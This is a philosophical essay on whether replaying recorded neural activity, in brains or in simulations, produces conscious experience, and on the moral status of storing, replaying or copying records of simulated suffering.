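Searle remarked that simulating digestion won't digest a pizza. Gidon and colleagues reply that a replay in the original organ is different. If we recorded a stomach's contractions and enzyme release and replayed them in the same stomach, it would digest food. If clamps made each muscle cell in a heart contract on schedule, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. They ask why replayed neurons shouldn't produce experience in the same way.

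Pumping means moving blood, so anything that makes the heart muscle contract in the right order is enough. This is why an artificial pacemaker can take over triggering heartbeats. During the replay, the blood still moves because the muscle squeezes it. The replay changes only the relations among the muscle cells, and those mattered to pumping just because they produced the right order of contraction.

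Other properties consist in how the parts of a system affect one another. SelfAwarePatterns' *From molecule minds to superminds* (2022) recounts Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam's comparison of a mind to a basketball game, which exists only while players are on the court doing certain things. Replayed neurons are active too, so this comparison alone doesn't exclude the replay. But suppose that motors move each player through the movements of last night's game, while a machine carries the ball along its old path. Spectators would see the same dribbles and dunks, but nobody would be passing to anybody, and a defender who jumped wouldn't be reacting to a shot. *Minds and Material Composition* similarly compares neurons that a central controller fires one by one to the light bulbs on a theatre marquee, because the neurons, like the bulbs, don't trigger one another.

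Hearts also have properties of this kind. In a healthy heart, each beat spreads from cell to cell. The replayed heart would not be conducting its own beat, even though it pumped well. A commenter made a similar point by comparing the replayed brain to a record and asking whether playing a record is playing music. When a record plays, the loudspeakers produce the sound without a drummer following a bassist.

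The comparison with the heart therefore doesn't settle the matter until we know whether experience is more like pumping or more like conducting a beat. Zuboff's scientists who thought that firing causes experience might find the comparison with pumping natural, because they treat experience as a product of the brain. Those who thought that experience is neural activity must decide whether that activity includes the effects of neurons on one another. We can tell that a heart is pumping by its effect on the blood, but we can't tell whether the participant sees green by the corresponding effect of her brain, the button press, because the replay produces it either way.

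One test for consciousness offers some support for the view that consciousness depends on neurons interacting. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response across the scalp. According to *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, the response is long-lasting, widespread and varied when people are awake or dreaming, but brief, local and stereotyped in deep dreamless sleep and some kinds of anaesthesia. If clamps controlled every neuron, the pulse couldn't change the firing of any of them, so the participant would probably test as unconscious. However, researchers developed the test in ordinary brains, where a change in how neurons interact also changes how they fire, so we can't tell from its success there whether consciousness depends on the interaction or the firing.

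Someone who thinks that experience consists in interaction can still agree with Maudlin that unused possibilities don't affect it, because the recording and the replay differ in what actually happened. *a* made *b* fire during the recording but not during the replay.

### Pain research and visual implants

Gidon and colleagues consider what the replay would mean for animal experiments, such as research on the brain circuits behind agonizing pain. If firing is enough for experience, the animal would suffer again each time researchers replayed the recording, and the work would be unacceptable without proper protection. If experience also requires neurons to influence one another, the replay would be like deep anaesthesia, except that researchers could study an active brain. The animal would show the same signs of agony in either case, so researchers couldn't use them to tell whether it felt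 anything. They would also need a recording, most obviously from an animal that had really been in pain.

The same disagreement affects implants for blind people. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already produce visual experiences, including colours, though they control only a limited number of neurons precisely. Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, extending the electrodes over a larger area would, past some size, weaken the patient's visual experience instead of improving it. This assumes that the implant overrides natural activity, as a clamp does. An electrode that only adds a stimulus leaves the neurons free to influence one another, so even a large implant of that kind might never weaken the experience.

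Asking the patient has the same problem as Papaioannou's version of Alice, although it looks like a better test than the button in the thought experiment because most of the patient's brain would still be working normally. If the rest of the brain received exactly the usual signals, the patient would describe the same picture whatever had happened to the experience. If the patient reported that the picture was fading, the implant must have changed those signals, and that change might explain the report without any loss of interaction inside the visual cortex.

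## A replay device that never has to act

A voltage clamp injects current only when a neuron's voltage differs from the recording. If someone replays the response to a green light while no green light is on, the clamps have to inject current to make up for the missing light. But if the same light is on and the neurons repeat the recorded activity by themselves, the clamps inject no current. In their 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues simulated this case and used it to argue against computational functionalism.

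### Five neurons and a green light

The simulated subject has a light sensor for eyes, two input nodes that stand for the relay between eye and cortex, and a "visual cortex" of five identical neurons, *a* to *e*. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it, so *d* receives signals from *a*, *b* and *c*. One input node feeds *a* and the other feeds *b*. No neuron fires without input.

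Red light turns on only the node that feeds *b*. Neuron *b* fires, but its signals are too weak to make any other neuron fire. Blue light does the same for *a*. Green light turns on both nodes, so *a* and *b* fire together. Their combined signals are strong enough to make *c* and *d* fire, and all five neurons end up firing. To keep the activity from running out of control, each spike halves the strength of the connections it travels along. The connections recover over the next second or so.

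Gidon and colleagues call this response to colour "hue-computation" and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is sufficient for seeing green. They invite anyone who thinks consciousness needs a larger network to substitute one. Their argument requires only that some computations are "core", meaning that changing how they respond to inputs affects experience. These are like a car's engine, which affects whether the car can move, unlike the motor that winds its windows. The simulation shows that a replay can change what a network computes. It does not measure consciousness, and any conclusion about what the subject experiences depends on the functionalist assumption.

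### Overwriting and correcting

The experimenters recorded the voltage of all five neurons under green light and then replayed the recording in two ways. A *feedforward replay* overwrites the neurons' voltages with the recorded ones, whatever the neurons are doing, so the neurons no longer affect one another, as if someone had cut their connections. A *feedback replay* works like a voltage clamp. It corrects a neuron only when its voltage departs from the recording, and does so much faster than the neuron can react.

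Without any light, both methods reproduce the recorded firing, but the feedback replay intervenes surprisingly little. It injected into *b* the same current that *b*'s input node had supplied in the original run. The clamp replaced the missing input, and the neurons in the ring could still drive one another. It therefore interferes less than the replay in the 2022 thought experiment, which Gidon and colleagues designed to eliminate the neurons' effects on one another.

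Under red light, *b* gets its usual input, so the clamp supplies only what *a* is missing. Under green light, it injects no current at all:

| Light | Amplifier | Neurons that fire | Clamp current replaces | Would a different light have changed the firing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | off | all five | nothing | yes |
| green | on | all five | nothing | no |
| red | off | *b* only | nothing | yes |
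| red | on | all five | the input to *a* | no |
| none | on | all five | the inputs to *a* and *b* | no |

The clamp stays idle only if the second run repeats the first exactly. A simulation can do this by reusing the random series of spikes that the input nodes sent in the first run, but a living brain never repeats itself exactly. Gidon and colleagues say that a replay there would replace the present noise in each neuron's electrical activity with the recorded noise, so the clamp would have to keep injecting small currents even under the same green light. The idle clamp is therefore an idealization, like the prepared table of random numbers in Muhlestein's experiment with Woody.

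### Two kinds of nothing

With green light and the amplifier off, the clamp does nothing because it has no power. With the amplifier on, it does nothing because the neurons already match the recording. Gidon and colleagues call these cases "Nothing type I" and "Nothing type II". In both, the same neurons fire at the same times and make one another fire in the usual way. But if the light had been red, the subject would have responded differently with the amplifier off, and the same way with it on. Gidon and colleagues use the term *counterfactual eraser* for a device that can remove the alternatives to what happens without changing what happens.

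The paradox follows from the working hypothesis that the subject sees green because of the computation. A computation includes rules for responding to other inputs, and the clamp leaves only a single fixed sequence. If that sequence were enough for experience, Putnam's rock would have experiences too. So the subject's experience should change, or even disappear, when someone turns on the amplifier, even though this has no effect on her brain activity.

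Gidon and colleagues argue that an external device can be part of a computation even while it does nothing. Their example is a Turing machine that normally follows its machine table. A feedforward replay bypasses the table and makes the machine write and move as it did in the recorded run. A feedback replay lets the machine follow the table and corrects it only if it departs from the recording. On the recorded tape the machine never departs, so the device does nothing, but on any other tape the device would force the machine through the same steps. They conclude that the device has changed the machine's rule, by an amount that depends on how many of the machine's states the recorded run leaves out.

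An eraser would put 510 of the blinker's 512 states out of reach. If the loss of experience depends on that proportion, then, oddly, two subjects with identical brain activity could lose different amounts of experience when someone turned on the amplifier, just because one had more unused states to lose.

### Does the idle clamp change anything?

A functionalist can answer that turning on the amplifier is a physical change. Electrodes now connect every neuron to a powered circuit, and ordinary physics explains why the brain would respond differently to red light. If experience depends on what a system is able to do, we should expect its experience to change when a machine takes away some of its abilities.

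Gidon and colleagues don't deny that the device is real, but they argue that this physical difference has no effect on how the brain's activity unfolds. The amplifier's circuits compare voltages but send nothing back. The functionalist's answer implies that the subject stops seeing green because of what a machine outside her head would have done if the light had been red. St Jules made the same objection about neurons that never fire.

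The disagreement resembles the one over Maudlin's metal strips, but the clamp is harder for a functionalist to handle. A functionalist can ignore the strips because they touch no part that acts, whereas the clamp removes alternatives from the neurons that are firing. Suppose a tester cuts all of *a*'s outgoing connections while the green light is on. With the amplifier off, *c*, *d* and *e* receive signals only from *b* and stay silent, as they do under red light. With the amplifier on, the clamp makes up for the missing signals and they fire on schedule, so P(*c* fires | do(cut *a*'s connections)) rises from 0 to 1. By the intervention test, *c* then doesn't depend on *a*, even though *a*'s signals helped to make *c* fire in the undisturbed run.

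The clamp resembles the second assassin, except that it keeps monitoring *c* until *c* fires, so Lewis's chain of dependences can't pick out the real cause. Gidon and colleagues therefore say they rely on a mechanistic account of causation instead. A functionalist who insists that every cause makes a difference could deny that the neurons still cause one another to fire under the idle clamp, but this seems no more plausible than denying that the first assassin killed the dictator.

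In a simpler example, someone plays the blinker in the Game of Life by Conway's rules while a supervisor holds the printed flipbook and corrects any counter that doesn't match. The player makes no mistakes, so the supervisor never touches the board. If a tester removed the centre counter of the row, the supervisor would put it back, and the column would follow as usual. The board therefore does no better than the flipbook on the erased-cell test. But the player still counts neighbours and lays out each frame from the last, which is all that playing the Game of Life involves.

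The flipbook with hidden computers passed the test although no page helped to produce the next. The supervised board is the reverse case, since each frame produces the next although no change would have any effect. Together, the two examples suggest that a functionalist should look at what actually causes each state, instead of insisting that the idle clamp must affect experience. Neuron *c* fires because of the signals from *a* and *b*, whether or not the amplifier is on, so the subject sees green in both cases. An overwriting replay would be different, because the recording would make *c* fire.

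This answer also deals with another example from Gidon and colleagues, in which a subject wears glasses that turn all light green. While she wears them, a red lamp can't make her brain respond as it normally does to red, but they say the glasses don't affect the computation behind her experience of green. They think a functionalist must treat the glasses and the clamp differently, because only the clamp changes how the cortex would respond to its inputs. If actual causation is what matters, the idle clamp doesn't affect the computation either.

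Klein's dispositional theory of implementation gives the same result. The neurons still tend to fire when they receive enough signals, just as a glass in a padded box is still fragile. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* takes a similar position in its reply to Maudlin. It counts only components that are "load-bearing" in a system's actual activity, which excludes disconnected back-ups and idle devices. The paper doesn't discuss the clamp, but this seems to exclude an idle clamp too, because removing it wouldn't change the neurons' activity.

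The paper's account isn't entirely straightforward to apply to the clamp, though, because it also defines a system's organization by how the system would respond to interventions, and the neurons would not respond normally with the amplifier on. To get the right answer, we have to ask how they would respond without the amplifier. This requires a principled way to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings.

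Campero and colleagues, who include Aru, cite the simulation to support the view that experience depends on what the brain actually does. They add Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This fits their view, but an anaesthetic changes both what the brain does and what it can do, so it can't show which of the two matters. "What the brain actually does" is also ambiguous, since it may include neurons making one another fire, which a functionalist can accept.

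### Frankfurt's controller

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a similar device in 1969 in an argument about moral responsibility. As Gidon and colleagues retell his example, a man called Jones plans to do something immoral. Without his knowledge, someone has implanted a device in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts. Jones could not have avoided the act, but Frankfurt concludes that he is still responsible, because he did it voluntarily.

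Frankfurt's example can't settle whether experience depends only on what actually happens, which is the point in dispute. We can explain why Jones acted without mentioning the implant, just as we can explain why *c* fired without mentioning the clamp, so it is natural to think that neither device matters. But responsibility concerns how an action came about, so it isn't surprising that an unused device is irrelevant to it.

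The two devices also differ in how much they control. Frankfurt's implant only has to ensure that Jones commits the act, perhaps by influencing a few neurons, so Jones could have hesitated or acted for a different reason without triggering it. A counterfactual eraser prescribes the activity of every neuron, so it would prevent even a moment's hesitation.

Gidon and colleagues then imagine an eraser in Jones's brain. They assume that someone already has a complete description of the brain activity that leads to the act, and that Jones goes through exactly this activity by himself. Frankfurt would hold him responsible, since he acted voluntarily and the eraser did nothing. But a functionalist who thinks the eraser reduces consciousness may have to say that Jones acted voluntarily with little or no experience. Gidon and colleagues ask whether such a functionalist could still blame him. The question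 is awkward because Jones deliberates through the same causal chain of brain events as he would have without the eraser. A functionalist who requires only actual causation can say that Jones was conscious throughout and leave the question of blame to Frankfurt's account.

### Integrated information theory

Some theorists accept that the idle clamp reduces consciousness. According to *integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, an experience corresponds to the whole pattern of causes and effects that a physical system makes possible within itself. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that this pattern includes whatever each subset of the system's parts can do beyond what its pieces can do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how integrated the whole pattern is.

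To calculate Φ, theorists start with a table of the probabilities that each possible state will lead to each possible next state. Consider again two parts, *x* and *y*, that exchange their values at every step. At present *x* is on and *y* is off, and a clamp holds a recording in which *x* is off and *y* is on at the next step:

| Present state of *x*, *y* | Next state, clamp off | Next state, clamp on |
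|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, on |
| off, on | on, off | off, on |
| **on, off** | **off, on** | **off, on** |
| on, on | on, on | off, on |

Only the third row describes what happens, and it is the same in both columns. With the clamp off, each part's next value depends on the other's present value, so cutting either connection would remove some of that dependence. With the clamp on, every present state leads to the same next state, so there is no dependence for a cut to remove. The clamp has removed the integration that Φ measures, although the system goes through the same states as before.

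One could object that the clamp is then part of the system and that its powers should count too. Gidon and colleagues reply that the clamp reacts much faster than neurons, and to tiny changes in voltage instead of whole spikes, so the theory shouldn't treat it as part of the neural network. Whether the clamp counts as a background condition or a change in how the neurons behave, it still restricts what the network can do.

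Campero and colleagues describe an example from the theory's proponents in which systems that do the same thing differ in Φ. Each of three small devices has three on-off units, counts eight input signals and then produces an output. The devices go through corresponding overall states in the same order, but their units affect one another in different ways. One device forms a highly integrated whole with a high Φ, another has a simpler structure and a lower Φ, and the third divides into two smaller systems. A functionalist who looked only at the devices' inputs and outputs would have to treat them alike.

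The theory also distinguishes what neurons can do to one another from what they are actually doing. A brain whose neurons were all silent could have a high Φ if they could still affect one another. In the five-neuron network, the neurons do make one another fire under the idle clamp, but this does little to keep Φ high once the clamp has removed their alternatives. So the theory and a functionalism based on actual causation lead to opposite verdicts.

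Gidon and colleagues find this verdict as counterintuitive as the functionalist one, but they don't think it refutes integrated information theory. They take functionalism to be about what a system does and integrated information theory to be about what a system is. The idle clamp changes what the system is but not what it does, so a supporter of integrated information theory should expect Φ to fall.

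This defence works, but some functionalists can use it too. Chalmers's definition of a computation includes what the system would do in states that never occur, so it also concerns what a system is and not just what it does on one occasion. If the theory's defenders can accept that an idle clamp reduces consciousness, so can a functionalist who uses this definition. The clamp creates a contradiction only for someone who also believes that experience depends on nothing but what actually happens, as Maudlin's fourth premise requires.

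As in the earlier replay, the subject's button press couldn't settle the question. Critics of integrated information theory raise a similar problem in the "unfolding argument", which *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates with a two-part system much like the one above. An engineer could replace *x* and *y* with a new pair of parts for each step, connected in a one-way chain. For any input up to the length of the chain, it would produce the same outputs as the original system. The theory assigns a Φ of zero to one-way networks, so it implies that the chain is unconscious, but nobody could confirm this from the chain's behavior. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that we should judge theories by how well they explain human consciousness. That standard is reasonable, but even a theory that did well on it would provide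 only indirect evidence about a brain with an idle clamp attached.

### Natural counterfactuals and machines

Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals" instead of computational ones. Natural counterfactuals are how a material would respond if conditions such as temperature, pressure or acidity changed. A chip and a piece of brain tissue might carry out the same computation at room temperature but respond very differently to heat. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* describes another proposal that ties the mind closely to its material, in which the brain's algorithms are inseparable from its chemistry, electrical fields and use of energy.

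In their view, nobody can erase natural counterfactuals without altering the brain's structure or dynamics. But the clamp appears to erase at least some of them, because if someone warmed the neurons, the clamp would correct any resulting change in their voltage. More importantly, a response to heat that never occurs is just as unused as a response to red light that never occurs. If it is absurd for experience to depend on one, it is hard to see why it should depend on the other.

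Gidon and colleagues warn against crediting AI with consciousness. They argue that the intuitions that rightly lead us to recognize consciousness in animals also make it easy for a computer program to mislead us. Hammond (2026) instead argues in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT have subjective experiences, though he too warns that humans are quick to detect agency. The simulation gives little reason to prefer either view, since a clamp would erase the alternatives in a dish of living neurons just as it does in a computer model. McLean rejects functionalism in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* but still thinks that conscious AI is possible. He points out that even if consciousness isn't a computation, whatever physical property produces it may also be useful, so engineers could end up building that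 property into AI systems to make them more capable.

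## Whether replaying, storing or copying a record can wrong anyone

No test can show for certain whether a replay has an experience, but the owner of a record still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a computer simulated a person in agony for an hour, and the simulated person really felt the pain. The run is over, and its owner has a file containing every state in order. The owner could store the file, replay it a thousand times, copy it or delete it.

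There is a simple argument that none of this would harm anyone:

1. Only things with experiences or interests of their own have moral status.
2. Only things whose states produce one another in the right way have experiences or interests.
3. The states in a record don't produce one another, even while it is playing.

If all three claims are true, the record has no moral status, so the owner can't harm or wrong it. The hour of agony was still terrible, but playing the file doesn't repeat it.

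### Where the argument is open to doubt

Few people doubt that consciousness bears on moral status. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that we plausibly owe different things to a patient in a permanent vegetative state and to one who is minimally conscious, because only the second sometimes has experiences. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defends the stronger claim that moral status requires consciousness, though he doesn't think it requires the capacity for pleasure or suffering.

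Peter Carruthers thinks that someone can be harmed without feeling anything bad. *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017) discusses Carruthers's example of Phenumb, who has goals and knows when he fails to reach them, but feels neither satisfaction nor regret. Carruthers finds it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser leans towards thinking that he doesn't, at least if none of his experiences are pleasant or unpleasant.

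Even if Carruthers is right, his view gives little reason to think a record can be wronged. A desire tends to make its owner act, as when Phenumb's desire to finish a project leads him to ask for help. In a flipbook of Phenumb, the page that shows him wanting help doesn't produce the page that shows him asking for it, so the book depicts a frustrated desire but has no desires itself.

The claim about causal structure is easier to dispute. Hardcastle allows that leaves in a brief, lucky arrangement could have an experience. Anyone who thinks neurons firing is enough for experience must allow the same for replays in a brain, including the replays of animal pain that Gidon and colleagues worry about.

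The third claim depends on the record and the machine that plays it. A player that computes most of the frames from the transition rule, like the codec that used Conway's rules, would recreate most of the original process. The owner would see the same pictures as with any other player, so an owner who relies on the argument has to know how the player works.

### Playing the file in an empty room

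Even if a recording of a simulated person's suffering involves no suffering itself, playing it could still wrong someone. If that person is still running on another computer, they may not want strangers to watch it. A market for such recordings would encourage people to run more simulations with real suffering. Watching them for fun might also make viewers more callous. But a recording may be the only evidence against whoever ran the simulation, which is a reason to keep it.

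We can separate these reasons from concern for the record itself by imagining that the owner plays the file a thousand times in a locked room with the screen off. Nobody watches, so the recorded person loses no more privacy than when the file was in storage. If the plays still seem wrong, the objection must be that somebody suffers during them.

Our immediate reactions are a poor guide here, because a recording can sound exactly like someone in distress. Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, gives the example of a recording of a baby's cry. It sounds awful, but it doesn't mean that anyone nearby needs help, and he thinks this reflective judgement should override the first reaction. A complete record of a brain is a harder case, since it reproduces what happened inside the person as well as the sounds they made.

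### A person on pause

Each frame of a complete record is also a *saved state*, from which the run could continue. If a page of the flipbook shows the blinker's row, a player can set out three counters to match and apply Conway's rules from there. Similarly, the owner can load frame 500 of the simulated person and apply the transition rule instead of fetching frame 501 from the file. If nothing else has changed, the computer will arrive at the same frame 501, but this time frame 500 will have produced it.

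This affects whether the owner may delete the file. Suppose the owner stopped the simulation at the end of the hour with the person still alive. That person's life could then continue only from the last frame, so deleting it looks more like killing a patient under anaesthetic than burning a diary. The comparison is imperfect because a patient wakes when the drug wears off, while a file does nothing until someone supplies a computer and a rule. But some of the criteria for moral status that Muehlhauser lists would cover beings that don't yet have the relevant abilities but could develop them, such as a human fetus. People who accept such a criterion might extend it to a paused person.

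If the run ended with the person's death, the owner could not resume the person's life from the last frame, but could resume it from an earlier one. Resuming without any change would put the person through the rest of the hour again, while removing the cause of the pain first would give them a different future. So even the record of a finished run contains states from which someone could be made to suffer or be spared suffering.

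In a discussion of *The conscious tape*, one reader asked whether you must turn on a dormant Turing machine you come across, if it has no input devices and matters morally. If you must, the reader continued, any later state of the machine can be encoded as its initial state plus a number *N*, so perhaps you could just start a counter and say that the machine is running. If you needn't, you might as well destroy it, because the machine would still exist, unaffected, as an abstract object.

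The blinker shows why the step counter isn't enough. "Row, 7" specifies the column, because seven steps from the row lead there. But changing the 7 to an 8 doesn't move any pieces on the board, and someone has to apply the rules to find out which state the new label specifies. The initial state and the number correspond to Chalmers's dial and clock, where whoever wrote the labels also had to work out the states.

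Someone replied that if the machine were a comatose patient, starting a stopwatch and declaring the patient well would not help them, and the survival of an abstract patient would not justify destroying them. This refutes both the argument about the counter and the excuse for destroying the machine. Tomasik similarly denies that a computation Plato merely imagines contains any emotion, apart from whatever Plato feels.

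As the first reader pointed out, the reply doesn't settle whether to turn the machine on. A patient who wakes from a coma can usually interact with the world, but a machine without inputs is more like a patient with no sense organs, who would wake to "a life of dreams and dark solitude". It isn't clear that waking such a patient would be a kindness. Another reader suggested making a safe copy and adding input and output devices. The first reader concluded that an intelligent agent's right to exist can't be separated from its right to interact with the world. That seems too strong, because people keep their right to exist while they are dreaming and cut off from the world. But the worry behind it is a good reason to ask what sort of life a saved state would resume before deciding that we owe it one.

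### Computing the run again

The owner could also load the first frame and compute the whole hour again. Each state would produce the next, so the argument from causal structure gives no reason to think this harmless. But the second run would be exactly like the first, which raises the question of whether it would contain more suffering or only the same suffering over again.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the two answers *Duplication* and *Unification*. Two brains in identical conscious states have two exactly similar experiences according to Duplication, and share a single experience according to Unification. He argues for Duplication by imagining someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to making it. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an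 exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere.

Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite. If it is, random processes will almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so Unification implies that nothing we do can cause pain that wouldn't have existed anyway. He thinks we should reject a view with this consequence. *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a mailing-list reply from 2008, calls this "wishful thinking" and suggests that ethics still applies because some histories are rarer than others.

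His other argument is about evidence, and is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get 3.1 degrees by mistake. We trust our result because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, the many correct measurements amount to no more distinct experiences than the rare mistakes do, and our result is no longer good evidence. A defender of Unification could give common experiences more weight than rare ones, as the mailing-list reply seems to suggest. But if an experience gains weight each time another brain has it, the view is hard to distinguish from Duplication in practice.

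The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by Zuboff, who wrote the story of the scattered brain. In a 1991 paper, Zuboff imagined two identical brains with identical inputs at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts of the two brains, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, there is no moment at which you cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that however we solve it, there is an experience at each end of the table throughout.

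If Bostrom is right, a thousand new runs contain a thousand hours of agony. His argument doesn't show the same for a thousand replays, because it assumes that each copy is a working brain or computer. He also considers a computer whose faulty parts don't respond to their inputs but happen to give the right outputs. He says that on Klein's account of computation, such a machine only mimics the program. A replay gets the right states from a file, not by luck, but its parts don't respond to one another either.

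A thought experiment of Bostrom's complicates the view that the idle clamp makes no difference to experience. To find out when one mind becomes two, he imagines a computer made of copper wires and draws an imaginary plane down the middle of every wire and component. No current crosses the plane. He then slides a thin insulator into it and moves the two halves apart. He argues that the second mind must appear when the insulator goes in, because only then could the halves respond differently to different inputs. But the current flows as before, so the insulator, like Maudlin's strips of metal, changes only what would have happened under other conditions. On Klein's account, the insulator can matter even if the idle clamp doesn't, because it gives each half its own tendencies to conduct or block a signal, and those tendencies belong to active parts. Someone who thinks that experience depends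 only on what actually happens must say that both minds were there before the insulator, or that there is still only one after it.

Aaronson's talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* raises a related puzzle. Some simulations are reversible, so a computer can calculate each state from either the one before it or the one after it. If the owner "untortures" the person by running the hour backwards, did the torture happen? The original run still took place, so the backward run at most adds something new. Playing the record backwards is a simpler case, because no frame depends on its neighbours in either direction.

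### Which processes deserve concern

Tomasik and Muehlhauser both sympathize with functionalism and have tried to say which processes they would care about. Tomasik proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. This seems to favour replays, but Tomasik recognizes that the test assumes there is a "you" in each version. He doubts this for a giant lookup table, which he thinks is probably not conscious because it finds the answers without going through the algorithm that would compute them.

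A replay shows every stage of the journey, so we can't infer his view of it from this remark. He does, however, hold that a static representation of a computation isn't the same as performing it. He also doubts that a single snapshot of a brain would matter much, even if someone had written out enough digits of pi to include one in a simple code. Both points count against the idea that storing a recording could wrong anyone. Replaying one is a less clear case, because he is undecided about whether a system must be able to respond correctly to other conditions. He sees reasons both for and against counting dust that blew about by chance and briefly mimicked the firing of a brain.

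Chalmers uses the requirement about other conditions to exclude the rock. Tomasik thinks that giving less weight to complicated interpretations can do much the same. This works for the rock, whose interpretation needs an enormous table. But a replayed frame is as simple to interpret as the original, so simplicity alone is no reason to care less about a replay than about the run it copies.

Muehlhauser tests his own judgements on short computer programs. One stores a number called `my_pain`, adds one to it over and over, and prints "My current pain level is 1", then 2, then 3, until someone stops it. He doesn't care about this program at all. If a programmer renames the number `my_pleasure` or `flibbertygibbets`, the computer goes through the same steps. Each number the program prints comes from the one before, as in the dormant machine's counter but not in the flipbook. Producing one state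 from another is therefore not enough for moral concern, and giving the state an alarming name makes no difference.

As Muehlhauser imagines more elaborate programs, he begins to worry that one might be conscious if someone wrote it and ran it. He worries when a program becomes too complicated for him to follow, and when its workings start to closely resemble his own experience. Because his worry is about a program that someone runs, it fits the view that a process matters and a description of one doesn't, although he considers the problem of the rock perhaps the most compelling objection to his kind of functionalism.

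### One per cent of a thousand replays

Someone who finds the argument from causal structure convincing may still not be certain of it. Let *S* be the suffering in the original hour, and suppose the owner gives a credence of 1% to the view that each replay contains as much. For 1,000 replays, the expected suffering is

0.01 × 1,000 × *S* = 10*S*.

By this calculation, playing the file a thousand times is ten times as bad as the original run, even though the owner is 99% sure it is harmless. Because the replays are all alike, the owner expects either no suffering or a thousand hours of it, rather than 10*S*.

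The 1% could also be a quantity of experience rather than a probability. Bostrom argues that if a computer's parts become gradually less reliable, the quantity of experience on a lucky run should fall gradually too, so a machine might have 0.85 of a mind whose pain feels just like anyone else's. If each replay had a hundredth of an experience, a thousand replays would certainly contain 10*S*. For Tomasik, who thinks we choose what to count as suffering, 1% might measure how much he cares about a replay. The arithmetic is the same on all three readings, but the owner can hope that nobody suffers at all only if the 1% is a probability.

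The calculation also assumes that playing the record is what adds the suffering. That is true on only one of three views about what experience requires. The table applies them to a printed book of the hour, counts in multiples of *S*, and follows Bostrom in counting duplicates separately:

| What experience requires | Leave the book closed | Flip through it 1,000 times | Print 1,000 more copies | Compute the run 1,000 more times |
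|---|---|---|---|---|
| states that produce one another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| states that appear one after another | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| the right content and nothing more | 1 | 0 extra | 1,000 extra | 1,000 extra |

If content alone is enough for experience, the closed book already contains the agony, and turning the pages adds no content. An owner who gives this view a 1% chance should worry about printing copies rather than reading the book, since a thousand copies would add an expected 10*S*. (Playing a file from a disk may be different, because the computer copies each frame into memory.) Burning the book may not help, because it depicts one hour of pain however long it exists. If duplicates don't count separately, none of these actions adds any pain, since the original run already contained the experience.

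So the owner needs a credence for each view, and it is hard to see how to choose one. Muehlhauser calls his own probabilities "made-up" and is unsure whether anyone should act on them. He does think a probability much below 1% is very hard to justify for the beings he is most interested in. But those are mainly animals, which have nervous systems and respond to what happens to them, so we can't assume that figure applies to a book. Lowering the credence from 1% to one in 100,000 reduces the expected suffering from a thousand replays from 10*S* to 0.01*S*, and the owner could not find out by experiment which credence is better.

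A fixed credence also makes repetition count for too much. At 1%, a forgotten computer that loops the file a million times produces an expected 10,000*S*, which could outweigh almost any suffering we are sure about. By the same reasoning, if someone has recorded a blissful afternoon, we should apparently play it on a loop in as many empty rooms as possible. Tomasik gives much more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness, so he could resist some of this. But most people would regard playing the recording in empty rooms as a waste of electricity, and they should be equally suspicious of the calculation when it implies that looping a record of suffering does great harm.

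Even a small credence that a replay involves suffering can affect what we should do. Leaving the player off is usually no trouble, so even a slight chance of agony is a good enough reason not to loop the file for fun. When caution takes effort, the owner has to compare it with what else that effort could achieve. Tomasik warns that we have a fixed amount of concern, and that giving it to abstract algorithms leaves less for animals that are being eaten alive. Sometimes a small credence also favours the replay. If a court needs to see what happened during the hour, it can play the file or compute the run again. If we have a 1% credence that the replay would involve suffering and are nearly certain that the new run would, playing the file carries about a hundredth of the expected harm.
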